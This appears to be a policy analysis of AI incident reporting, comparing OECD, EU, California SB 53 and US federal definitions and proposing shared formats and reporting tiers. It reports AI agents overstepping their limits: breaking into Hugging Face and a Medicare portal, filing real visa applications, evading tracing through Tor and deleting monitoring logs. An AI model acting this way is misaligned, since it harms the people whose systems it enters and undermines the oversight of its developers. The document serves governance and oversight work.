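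One entry in the OECD monitor shows how coders could classify the same incident differently. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) states that a malfunction of Anthropic's models, due to misconfigured test environments, "directly caused" the unauthorised access. The OECD's reporting framework, however, gives incorrect configuration as an example of operator error, which it classes as an indirect link. A careful coder could therefore record malfunction, operator error or both. A researcher counting incidents that resulted from human error would find the breaches only if the coder had recorded operator error.

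### A crosswalk for the visa applications

An Anthropic model submitted incomplete US visa applications during testing. This is a useful case for a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one definition to those of another. Nobody was hurt, and the basic facts are public.

Difficulties arise even before an incident is coded, in deciding how to count and date it. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that an AI model submitted 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. A database could record this as 20 events, as two, or as one event with a common cause. If it used the OECD's field for the first known occurrence, it would date the case to 2025, although Anthropic disclosed it in October 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it could have applied only to the May 2026 application.

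PJ Media notes that Anthropic's public report did not name the agency in its account of the practice form that would not load. The State Department supplied the visa figures separately. Two coders, one with only Anthropic's report and the other with only the department's statement, might therefore record the same case twice.

The table treats the 20 applications as one event.

| Information | OECD framework | EU serious incident | SB 53 critical safety incident | Federal control incident |
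|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the event count? | Yes, most plausibly as a hazard | Probably not | No | Probably, if the action was "significant" |
| Harm | Mandatory field; "other" fits best | None of the four harms | No death, injury or catastrophic risk | Not required |
| Link to the AI | Direct cause, human error or both | Direct or indirect, but only to a harm | No qualifying harm, and no known deception of the developer | Uninstructed action by the agent |
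| Limits the agent exceeded | No field; free text only | Not part of the definition | Only if the agent deceived its developer | Central to the definition |
| Testing or ordinary use | No field; "research and development" comes closest | Most testing before release is exempt | A report must say whether internal use was involved | Mainly training and evaluation |
| Model version | Optional field | Not part of the definition | Not a required item | Not part of the definition |
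| Several systems interacting | Optional tick box with a short answer | Refers to one AI system | Refers to one frontier model | Covers "one or more" agents |

Plain facts are the easiest part of an incident report to share, because any authority could reuse the date, the developer's name, the country, the description and the action taken. Under action taken, a report could include, for example, that Anthropic notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and restricted some kinds of internet access during tests, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The EU's reports on general-purpose models include similar information.

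Judgements do not transfer well between reporting formats. The OECD's list of harms has no option for "none", so a coder who calls the event a hazard must either choose "other" or name a harm that might have followed. The public accounts do not help much with this choice. Anthropic said that the newly disclosed cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House described the unauthorised and fraudulent use of government systems. A coder who relied on the White House statement might add "failure to comply with legal frameworks", while one who relied on Anthropic's might not.

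Records made under the federal definition lose the most information when converted. An American agency would want to know that the agent used the real form instead of the practice one it was supposed to use. In an OECD record, that fact would appear only in the free-text description, where software that sorts records by category would miss it. The record's label would change from "control incident" to "hazard", which also covers a faulty system that nobody has switched on. Nobody could reverse the conversion from the label alone, because most hazards have nothing to do with agents. The event probably counts under neither the EU's definition nor California's, so converting the record for either would lose everything.

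Somebody could fill in all seven of the OECD's mandatory fields for this case from newspaper articles. But PJ Media identifies the system only as "a testing model", which doesn't give UK AISI enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A record can therefore be complete by the OECD's standard and still be of little use to an evaluator.

Reports from the affected organisation could fill some of the gaps. TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of what it did as a claim and relying on the logs of the system that received its actions. In the visa case, the State Department could count the applications without Anthropic's records. The OECD's form would let the department submit its own report, whereas the main duties in the EU and California fall on developers.

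### What financial regulators agreed

The closest precedent comes from finance. A bank that operates in five countries may have to describe one computer failure on five different forms. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*, a common format for reporting cyber and other operational incidents.

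FIRE standardises what goes into a report, so authorities can keep their own rules on when a report is required. One regulator could require a report when a bank's payments fail for two hours, and another when a failure affects 10,000 customers. If both used FIRE, a bank whose failure met both tests could reuse most of its answers, and the two regulators could compare them. The FSB (2025) also designed FIRE to work with existing reporting systems and let authorities introduce it in phases.

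The *FIRE Field Reference* (2025), an unofficial guide to the format, lists 87 items, of which 19 are essential in the first report, 33 in an interim report and 48 in the final one. The type of incident is optional at first and becomes essential once the firm has resolved the incident.

This staging would suit AI incidents. In the earlier example of an invoice agent that makes a strange payment, the developer could report the payment on the first day, leave the cause blank, and fill it in once investigators know whether an attacker was behind it. An authority could then get the report early and still count the case correctly once the cause is known.

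FIRE is not binding, so national regulators can adopt all, part or none of it, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework* (2025). The Financial Stability Institute, which trains financial supervisors, published a summary of the format in February 2026. It is unclear how many authorities have built FIRE into their own rules, so FIRE is better evidence that regulators can agree on a format than that they will use it.

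The comparison between financial and AI incident reporting also has limits. According to FSI's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), financial authorities use incident reports mainly to track disruptions at firms they regulate. These authorities have similar jobs, and a disruption has features that everyone can measure, such as when it began, when it ended and how many customers it affected. An AI incident may lack these features. For example, when an agent submits a visa application, nothing is disrupted and the incident has no obvious end.

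A bank also usually knows when its own payments have stopped, while a developer may first hear about its agent's actions from a stranger. An AI format would therefore need to combine reports from several parties, including victims with no link to the developer. The recipients also want different information. A market surveillance authority may only need to know which product to take off the market, whereas UK AISI would want the full log.

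### Categories that move

Even agreed categories can change meaning as the technology changes. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a presentation by one of the people behind the AI Incident Database, separates accidents, in which the harm is unintentional; security incidents, in which the AI system is the target; and misuse, in which somebody intends the harm. McGregor points out that misuse becomes a security incident once a model has safeguards, because anyone who gets it to fulfil a request against its developer's intentions has broken through a defence.

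The same act can therefore fall into different categories at different times. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write a phishing email in March has misused it. If the developer adds a filter in April and the fraudster bypasses it in May, he has caused a security incident. The developer's figures would show misuse falling and security incidents rising, even if the fraudster sent the same email to the same people both times.

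NIST's plans divide incidents differently. Raunak and Cihon group misuse with malfunction and separate both from attacks on AI systems, but much of that misuse would count as an attack under McGregor's reasoning. The label can also affect who sees a report. Wei and Heim warn that sharing details of security vulnerabilities carries risks, but say that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. If an authority filed the phishing case as a security incident, it might restrict the record to a few cybersecurity staff, and researchers who study fraud would not see it.

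Recording the facts separately would reduce this problem. If every record stated what the user asked for, whether a safeguard was in place and whether it failed, analysts could regroup old cases when the categories changed. The OECD framework has only free-text fields for such details.

### NIST's plans for common terms and formats

NIST has the clearest programme for closing these gaps. Participants in its May workshop wanted common terms and formats, and the workshop report also highlights the need for detailed records of the models, agents, data sources, infrastructure and outside suppliers behind a deployed system, according to ExecutiveGov. The OECD framework omits several of these or makes them optional.

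MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine what is needed for AI incident reporting and information sharing, including how its existing guidance could cover technical evidence and the context of an incident. This could lead to changes in SP 800-150, its guide to sharing information about cyber threats. Separate work could establish common concepts for tracing what an AI system did.

Agents make the evidence harder to standardise. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators can struggle to reproduce an incident. The OECD's optional field for "steps to reproduce" suits a fault that appears every time the steps are followed. For an agent, it would be more useful to report how often the behaviour appeared in repeated runs, such as 3 out of 50, along with the model version and settings.

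The October guidance on control incidents already provides some common terms. Members of Task Group 8, part of a NIST consortium, commented on the guidance before its release, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST wants the group to keep discussing how to monitor and contain agents. The guidance also recommends that organisations score the severity of incidents. If each company invents its own scale, a "level 3" incident at OpenAI may differ in severity from one at Google.

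The federal terms may spread through private agreements before any regulator adopts them. The National Law Review predicts that the definitions of control incidents and near-misses will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence parties demand in lawsuits. An insurer that asked every AI developer the same questions about control incidents could collect more comparable records than any government has. But the insurer would own those records, and regulators and safety institutes would have no right to see them.

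## Proposals for common and lower reporting thresholds

A shared format is useful only for events that someone reports, and developers had no clear duty to report most of the AI agent incidents of 2026. Several proposals from the second half of that year would lower the reporting thresholds. Others would make companies more willing to report, or require someone to investigate why an incident happened.

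### Near misses, and what they come near to

The broadest set of changes comes from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. In its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, Zaheed Kara points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers' own announcements, and that none came to light through the reporting laws. Two of his seven recommendations would lower the threshold by extending the laws to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

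How much each change would add depends on what the law already covers. Suppose an unreleased model tries to break into a hospital's network during a test and fails. California's SB 53 already covers models before release, so the state would mainly need to add near misses. The EU would probably need to add both near misses and incidents before release, because the AI Act leaves out harm that did not occur and exempts most testing before release.

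Even in California, adding near misses to SB 53 might not make breaches like that of Hugging Face reportable. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the corresponding near miss is a loss of control that almost hurt somebody. The Hugging Face breach does not appear to have come close to hurting anyone. To cover such breaches, lawmakers would have to make loss of control reportable even when it does no damage, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. A near miss would then mean a near loss of control, as it does in the US federal guidance.

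*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI development as a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power and aviation, and calls for mandatory reports of incidents that could threaten national security. But it covers only incidents after deployment. Many of the breakouts of 2026, including all of Anthropic's known break-ins, happened during tests, so the case for including tests is stronger now than in 2025.

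### OpenAI's request to California

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's definition, which covers conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the state's AI law.

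This trigger is clearer than a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the word "could" means it would cover some failed attempts. But it fits the Hugging Face breach much better than some of the year's other incidents. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would count, because the agent reached non-public files. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications probably would not, since neither agent appears to have broken through anyone's security. An agent that deleted its developer's own monitoring logs would not count either, because no outside organisation is involved. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules to stop models getting around internal controls, but those rules would not necessarily require a report if a model did so anyway.

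In the passages Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for monitoring but does not say who should receive the results. A duty to monitor would still help, because a developer cannot report an event it has not noticed.

OpenAI's preferred wording could matter outside California. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) explains that the company favours "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that can later form the basis of a national standard. Other states that copied OpenAI's trigger would also inherit its gaps.

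California does not appear to have amended SB 53 in response. The request came about ten days before the legislature's usual end-of-August deadline for passing bills, so a change in 2026 was unlikely. In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a first step that California will have to build on. They also warn that, because the technology changes so quickly, governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

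### Too many reports, unclear words and cost

One objection to a lower threshold is that it would produce too many reports. Suppose a developer's agents run 500 million times a year and take a forbidden but harmless step once in every 100,000 runs. If the law required a report for each one, the regulator would receive 5,000 reports a year from that company, or about 14 a day. Most would describe an agent opening a forbidden web page, and the regulator could miss a report of a real break-in among them.

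Unclear wording is another problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares the phrase "critical safety incident" to the trigger in the US cyber-incident reporting law of 2022. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials had still not settled what was reportable. The institute argues that nobody can enforce a reporting duty until the government defines its terms. The term "near miss" could easily cause the same problem.

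The cost objection to a lower threshold is weaker than it looks, because the main expense is finding incidents, not reporting them. OpenAI searched 50 petabytes of data after the July breach, using AI to flag material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Writing up what the search found would cost far less. A developer that already monitors its agents would pay little extra under a lower threshold. A developer that doesn't could face a large bill, but regulators have the most reason to worry about its agents.

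Severity tiers could reduce all these problems. The EU's Code of Practice already sets different deadlines for different harms, and tiers would extend that approach to events that nobody has to report today. A simple scheme might look like this:

| Tier | Example | What the developer sends | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | An agent's action contributes to a death | A first notice, then a full report with logs | Within 24 hours for the notice |
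| Serious | An agent breaks into another organisation, or a thief copies a model's weights | A short notice, then a report in stages | Within 72 hours for the notice |
| Near miss | An agent tries to break in and fails, or deletes its monitoring logs | A one-page entry in a standard format | Every three months |
| Minor | An agent opens a forbidden web page during a test | The number of cases and the number of runs searched | Every three months |

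Suppose that 10 of the 5,000 events are serious, 200 are near misses and the rest are minor. The regulator would receive 10 urgent notices a year, plus a quarterly file with about 50 short entries on near misses and a total for the minor events. A safety institute could also use the number of runs searched to calculate how often each kind of event happens. California could collect reports on the two lower tiers with the regular summaries that large developers already send it.

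Tiers make classification mistakes less harmful, though they do not make unclear terms precise. Under SB 53, if a developer decides that an event falls below the threshold, the state receives no report. With tiers, a developer that wrongly filed a break-in as a near miss would report it late and in less detail, but the regulator could still notice the entry and ask for more information.

Companies would be tempted to choose the lowest tier they could defend. Lawmakers could limit this by defining the tiers with checkable facts, such as whether an agent reached a system outside its test. The regulator could also inspect a random sample of the events filed as minor. If a developer had misfiled 5% of these events, a sample of 50 would include at least one misfiled event about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50).

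### What nine other industries chose

Lower thresholds also give a company more chances to incriminate itself. Wei and Heim looked at how US reporting systems handle this risk in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe reporting systems by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for SB 53 and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they call the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator.

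| Design choice | Options | SB 53 | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, backed by fines | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders; various recipients | Developers and the public, to Cal OES | People who work in aviation, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, and weight theft that hurts somebody | Safety |
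| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | Harm, except for some deception | Includes near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Anonymous |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Optional sharing and an anonymised annual report | Sharing of lessons |

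Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run the mandatory systems and that bodies without enforcement powers are better placed to win voluntary reporters' trust. Regulators can have a reason not to look for incidents, since many reports may suggest that they are doing a poor job. However, they are useful recipients of complaints from the public, which have made products safer, especially where the regulator could act on them.

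Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and for accountability. They may also need separate channels for different groups of people who report incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. In the wildlife-collision study that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% from other sources. For AI, the equivalent groups might be outside testers, cloud providers and the companies that deploy agents.

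*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other organisations and individuals could report voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have an easy-to-use channel. One authority would set minimum requirements and a standard classification for all three channels. The proposal is based partly on experience in healthcare, where relying on voluntary reports left incidents out and produced data that could not be compared.

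They found no significant legislation of this kind in the United States when they wrote. By late 2026 most of the channels existed. SB 53 made some reports mandatory and opened a channel for the public, and the federal agencies were asking for voluntary reports. But no single authority had set common requirements, so the channels lacked the classification that was meant to connect them in the hybrid scheme.

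### Safe harbours and confidential reports

A safe harbour protects a company from certain penalties for what it reports, provided it meets set conditions. GovAI recommends trying this out to encourage candid, early reports.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into an accounting firm, and its developer realises it skipped a safety check it had publicly promised. The developer reports the break-in within 72 hours and admits to skipping the check. Under a safe harbour, California's Attorney General could not use that admission to fine the developer, but could still impose a fine if an employee independently revealed the same failure. The accounting firm could also still sue for its losses.

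A careless company might avoid punishment by reporting everything, but conditions on a safe harbour can partly prevent this. The FAA waives penalties only for promptly reported, unintentional violations, and not for crimes or accidents. An AI safe harbour could also start with near misses, where no injured person's claim to justice is at stake.

A more serious weakness is that each authority can make promises only about its own powers. If California waived its fines, the US Federal Trade Commission could still investigate the company, and the European Commission could still fine it. A developer's lawyers would probably base their advice on the harshest regulator that might obtain the report, so a safe harbour in one state could increase reporting less than its supporters hope.

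Anonymity, which aviation relies on, would suit individual employees better than companies. Hundreds of engineers at one developer might see a particular log, so a report from one of them need not reveal who sent it. Confidentiality is more realistic for companies, meaning that the recipient would know which developer had reported but would not tell the public or the regulator that issues fines.

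In the United States, CAISI would be the closest equivalent to NASA because it tests models but does not regulate them. NASA's role works because the FAA has agreed to stay out of the process and limits its own use of the reports. CAISI would need the same commitment from the White House task force and the enforcement agencies represented on it.

### Investigations, evidence and repairs

People who report an incident candidly on the first day can describe what happened but often don't yet know why. GovAI therefore recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and notes that the EU does not require them. In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed a permanent investigation agency modelled on the boards that investigate the root causes of transport accidents.

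The best-known US example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which cannot regulate or fine anyone. Wei and Heim explain that the board lets outside experts and affected companies take part in its investigations and is insulated from politics. Companies have a reason to take part because they get access to information about the incident. An equivalent board for AI could choose its own questions, whereas after the Hugging Face breach METR and Redwood had to agree not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

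Such a board might struggle to find enough independent experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works at Cal OES. A board would also need enough staff to act quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this problem about a proposal for mandatory pre-release testing, which would let a developer release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline. An understaffed board would likewise have little effect if a developer could resume work whenever an investigation ran late.

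GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were responsible. Developers could attach a digital signature to their agents' traffic, but an agent that has escaped might remove it or hide where its traffic comes from, as one did through the Tor network in UK AISI's test. It would be safer if developers also kept records of every outside system their agents contact, so that they could check them against a time and an address provided by a victim.

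Those records are useful only if developers still have them when someone asks, so GovAI recommends that the rules specify which data developers must preserve. A large company could afford the storage. At roughly $20 per terabyte per month, a common cloud price, keeping the 50 petabytes that OpenAI searched would cost about $1 million a month, and archival storage is cheaper. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle, because the logs can contain customers' data.

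Finally, someone has to check that repairs work. GovAI wants developers to submit plans for fixing failures, authorities to confirm that the changes happen, and the whole industry to learn from them. A tester could repeat the original scenario with the repaired system and count how often the behaviour returns. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen the organisations able to evaluate AI, which could run such tests.

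Companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord promised controls to stop models accessing systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA. They also agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The auditors could also check repairs, but the White House's announced milestones do not require companies to report incidents or share the auditors' findings.

### Singapore's pilot

At an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small, voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that participants would first agree on a common set of incident categories and a list of the information to share. They would then explore secure ways to collect and exchange it, and only later consider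 a wider framework.

Most existing reporting duties fall on developers, but Wong wants users to report incidents too. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* explains that governments and businesses encounter serious failures and near misses themselves, which may not trigger any existing duty. If an AI agent at a port authority tried to change shipping records without permission and a clerk stopped it, the port could report this without waiting for the developer to notice. The port would know what the agent tried to do but probably not why, so investigators would still need the developer's logs.

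No country or company appears to have publicly joined the pilot by early December. Finland and Norway, which hosted the October meeting, announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They gave no timetable and did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

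The meeting followed a September call for international control of frontier AI, including shared reporting of serious safety incidents. About 30 countries have endorsed the call, but The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* notes that the United States and China have not. Endorsing the call does not commit a country to the pilot.

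A separate agreement in November addressed some of the same issues. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. The governments include Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Singapore, the United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. The wording suggests that the American term "control incident" is spreading, even though the US government did not sign.

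The declaration creates no new duty to report. The signatories agreed only that it was worth exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak.

Singapore has also asked developers directly for faster notice. Its security minister, K. Shanmugam, wants governments to hear about incidents in real time, but he described the talks with companies as "a work in progress", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026). OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it did not commit to a deadline.

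The Medicare breach shows how much can depend on that confidence. OpenAI's agent entered the portal in June, the company identified the breach in August, and Australia heard about it on 10 September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told The Straits Times that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as the company does. He supports common standards but thinks each government should set its own deadline. An early notice followed by a fuller report would satisfy both kinds of government, so this should be one of the easier disagreements for a pilot to settle.

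### Three ways to connect the rules

Governments could adopt one definition of a reportable incident, accept reports that companies have already filed elsewhere, or use a common report format while keeping their own reporting triggers. The table shows what each option would require and which 2026 incidents it would have covered.

| Route | What governments would have to do | What it would have caught in 2026 |
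|---|---|---|
| One shared definition | Amend the AI Act and the state laws, and pass a federal law to make it binding across the United States | With California's definition, no agent breakout clearly. With the EU Code's cybersecurity breaches, probably the successful break-ins. With the federal definition of a control incident, probably most cases, including the visa applications |
| Mutual recognition | Trust one another's rules, change some laws and arrange to protect confidential information | Nothing new, although other regulators might have received OpenAI's EU report on Hugging Face |
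| Shared format, separate triggers | Agree on fields and change their forms; new laws may be unnecessary | No additional mandatory reports, but the reports that did exist would have been easier to compare |

One shared definition would be simplest for companies, and a broad one would have covered the most incidents. But governments may find it easier to agree on a narrow definition. For example, New York's 2025 bill might have covered several of the 2026 breakouts, but the state then replaced the bill's list of incidents with California's narrower one.

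Mutual recognition mainly saves companies from filing twice. If California had accepted EU reports in place of its own, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face would have reached Cal OES only if the agreement also covered events below California's threshold. An agreement to share every report would be more useful, but it would need a confidentiality arrangement between the EU and a US state, and a developer might share less with the EU if it knew that California's Attorney General would read the same report.

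A shared format is politically the easiest option, since a government can use the same fields as its neighbours without accepting their view of which incidents are serious. Financial regulators have already agreed on such a format. A shared format also suits Singapore's approach. Tan Kiat How, a minister in its digital ministry, said countries need common ground on matters such as incident reporting but do not all have to regulate AI the same way (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

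A shared reporting format would not produce more reports by itself, so the more promising plan is to agree on a format first and then let each legislature add lower reporting tiers to its own law. Governments would not have to wait for a treaty, and a state that lowered its threshold would immediately produce records that others could use.

If California had combined the shared format with the tiers described above, the Hugging Face breach would have counted as a serious incident. OpenAI would have had to notify Cal OES by 23 July, three days after it identified its agents, and could have reused most of its answers in its report to the AI Office. The visa application that an Anthropic model submitted in May would have appeared in a quarterly file, if Anthropic had noticed it by then.
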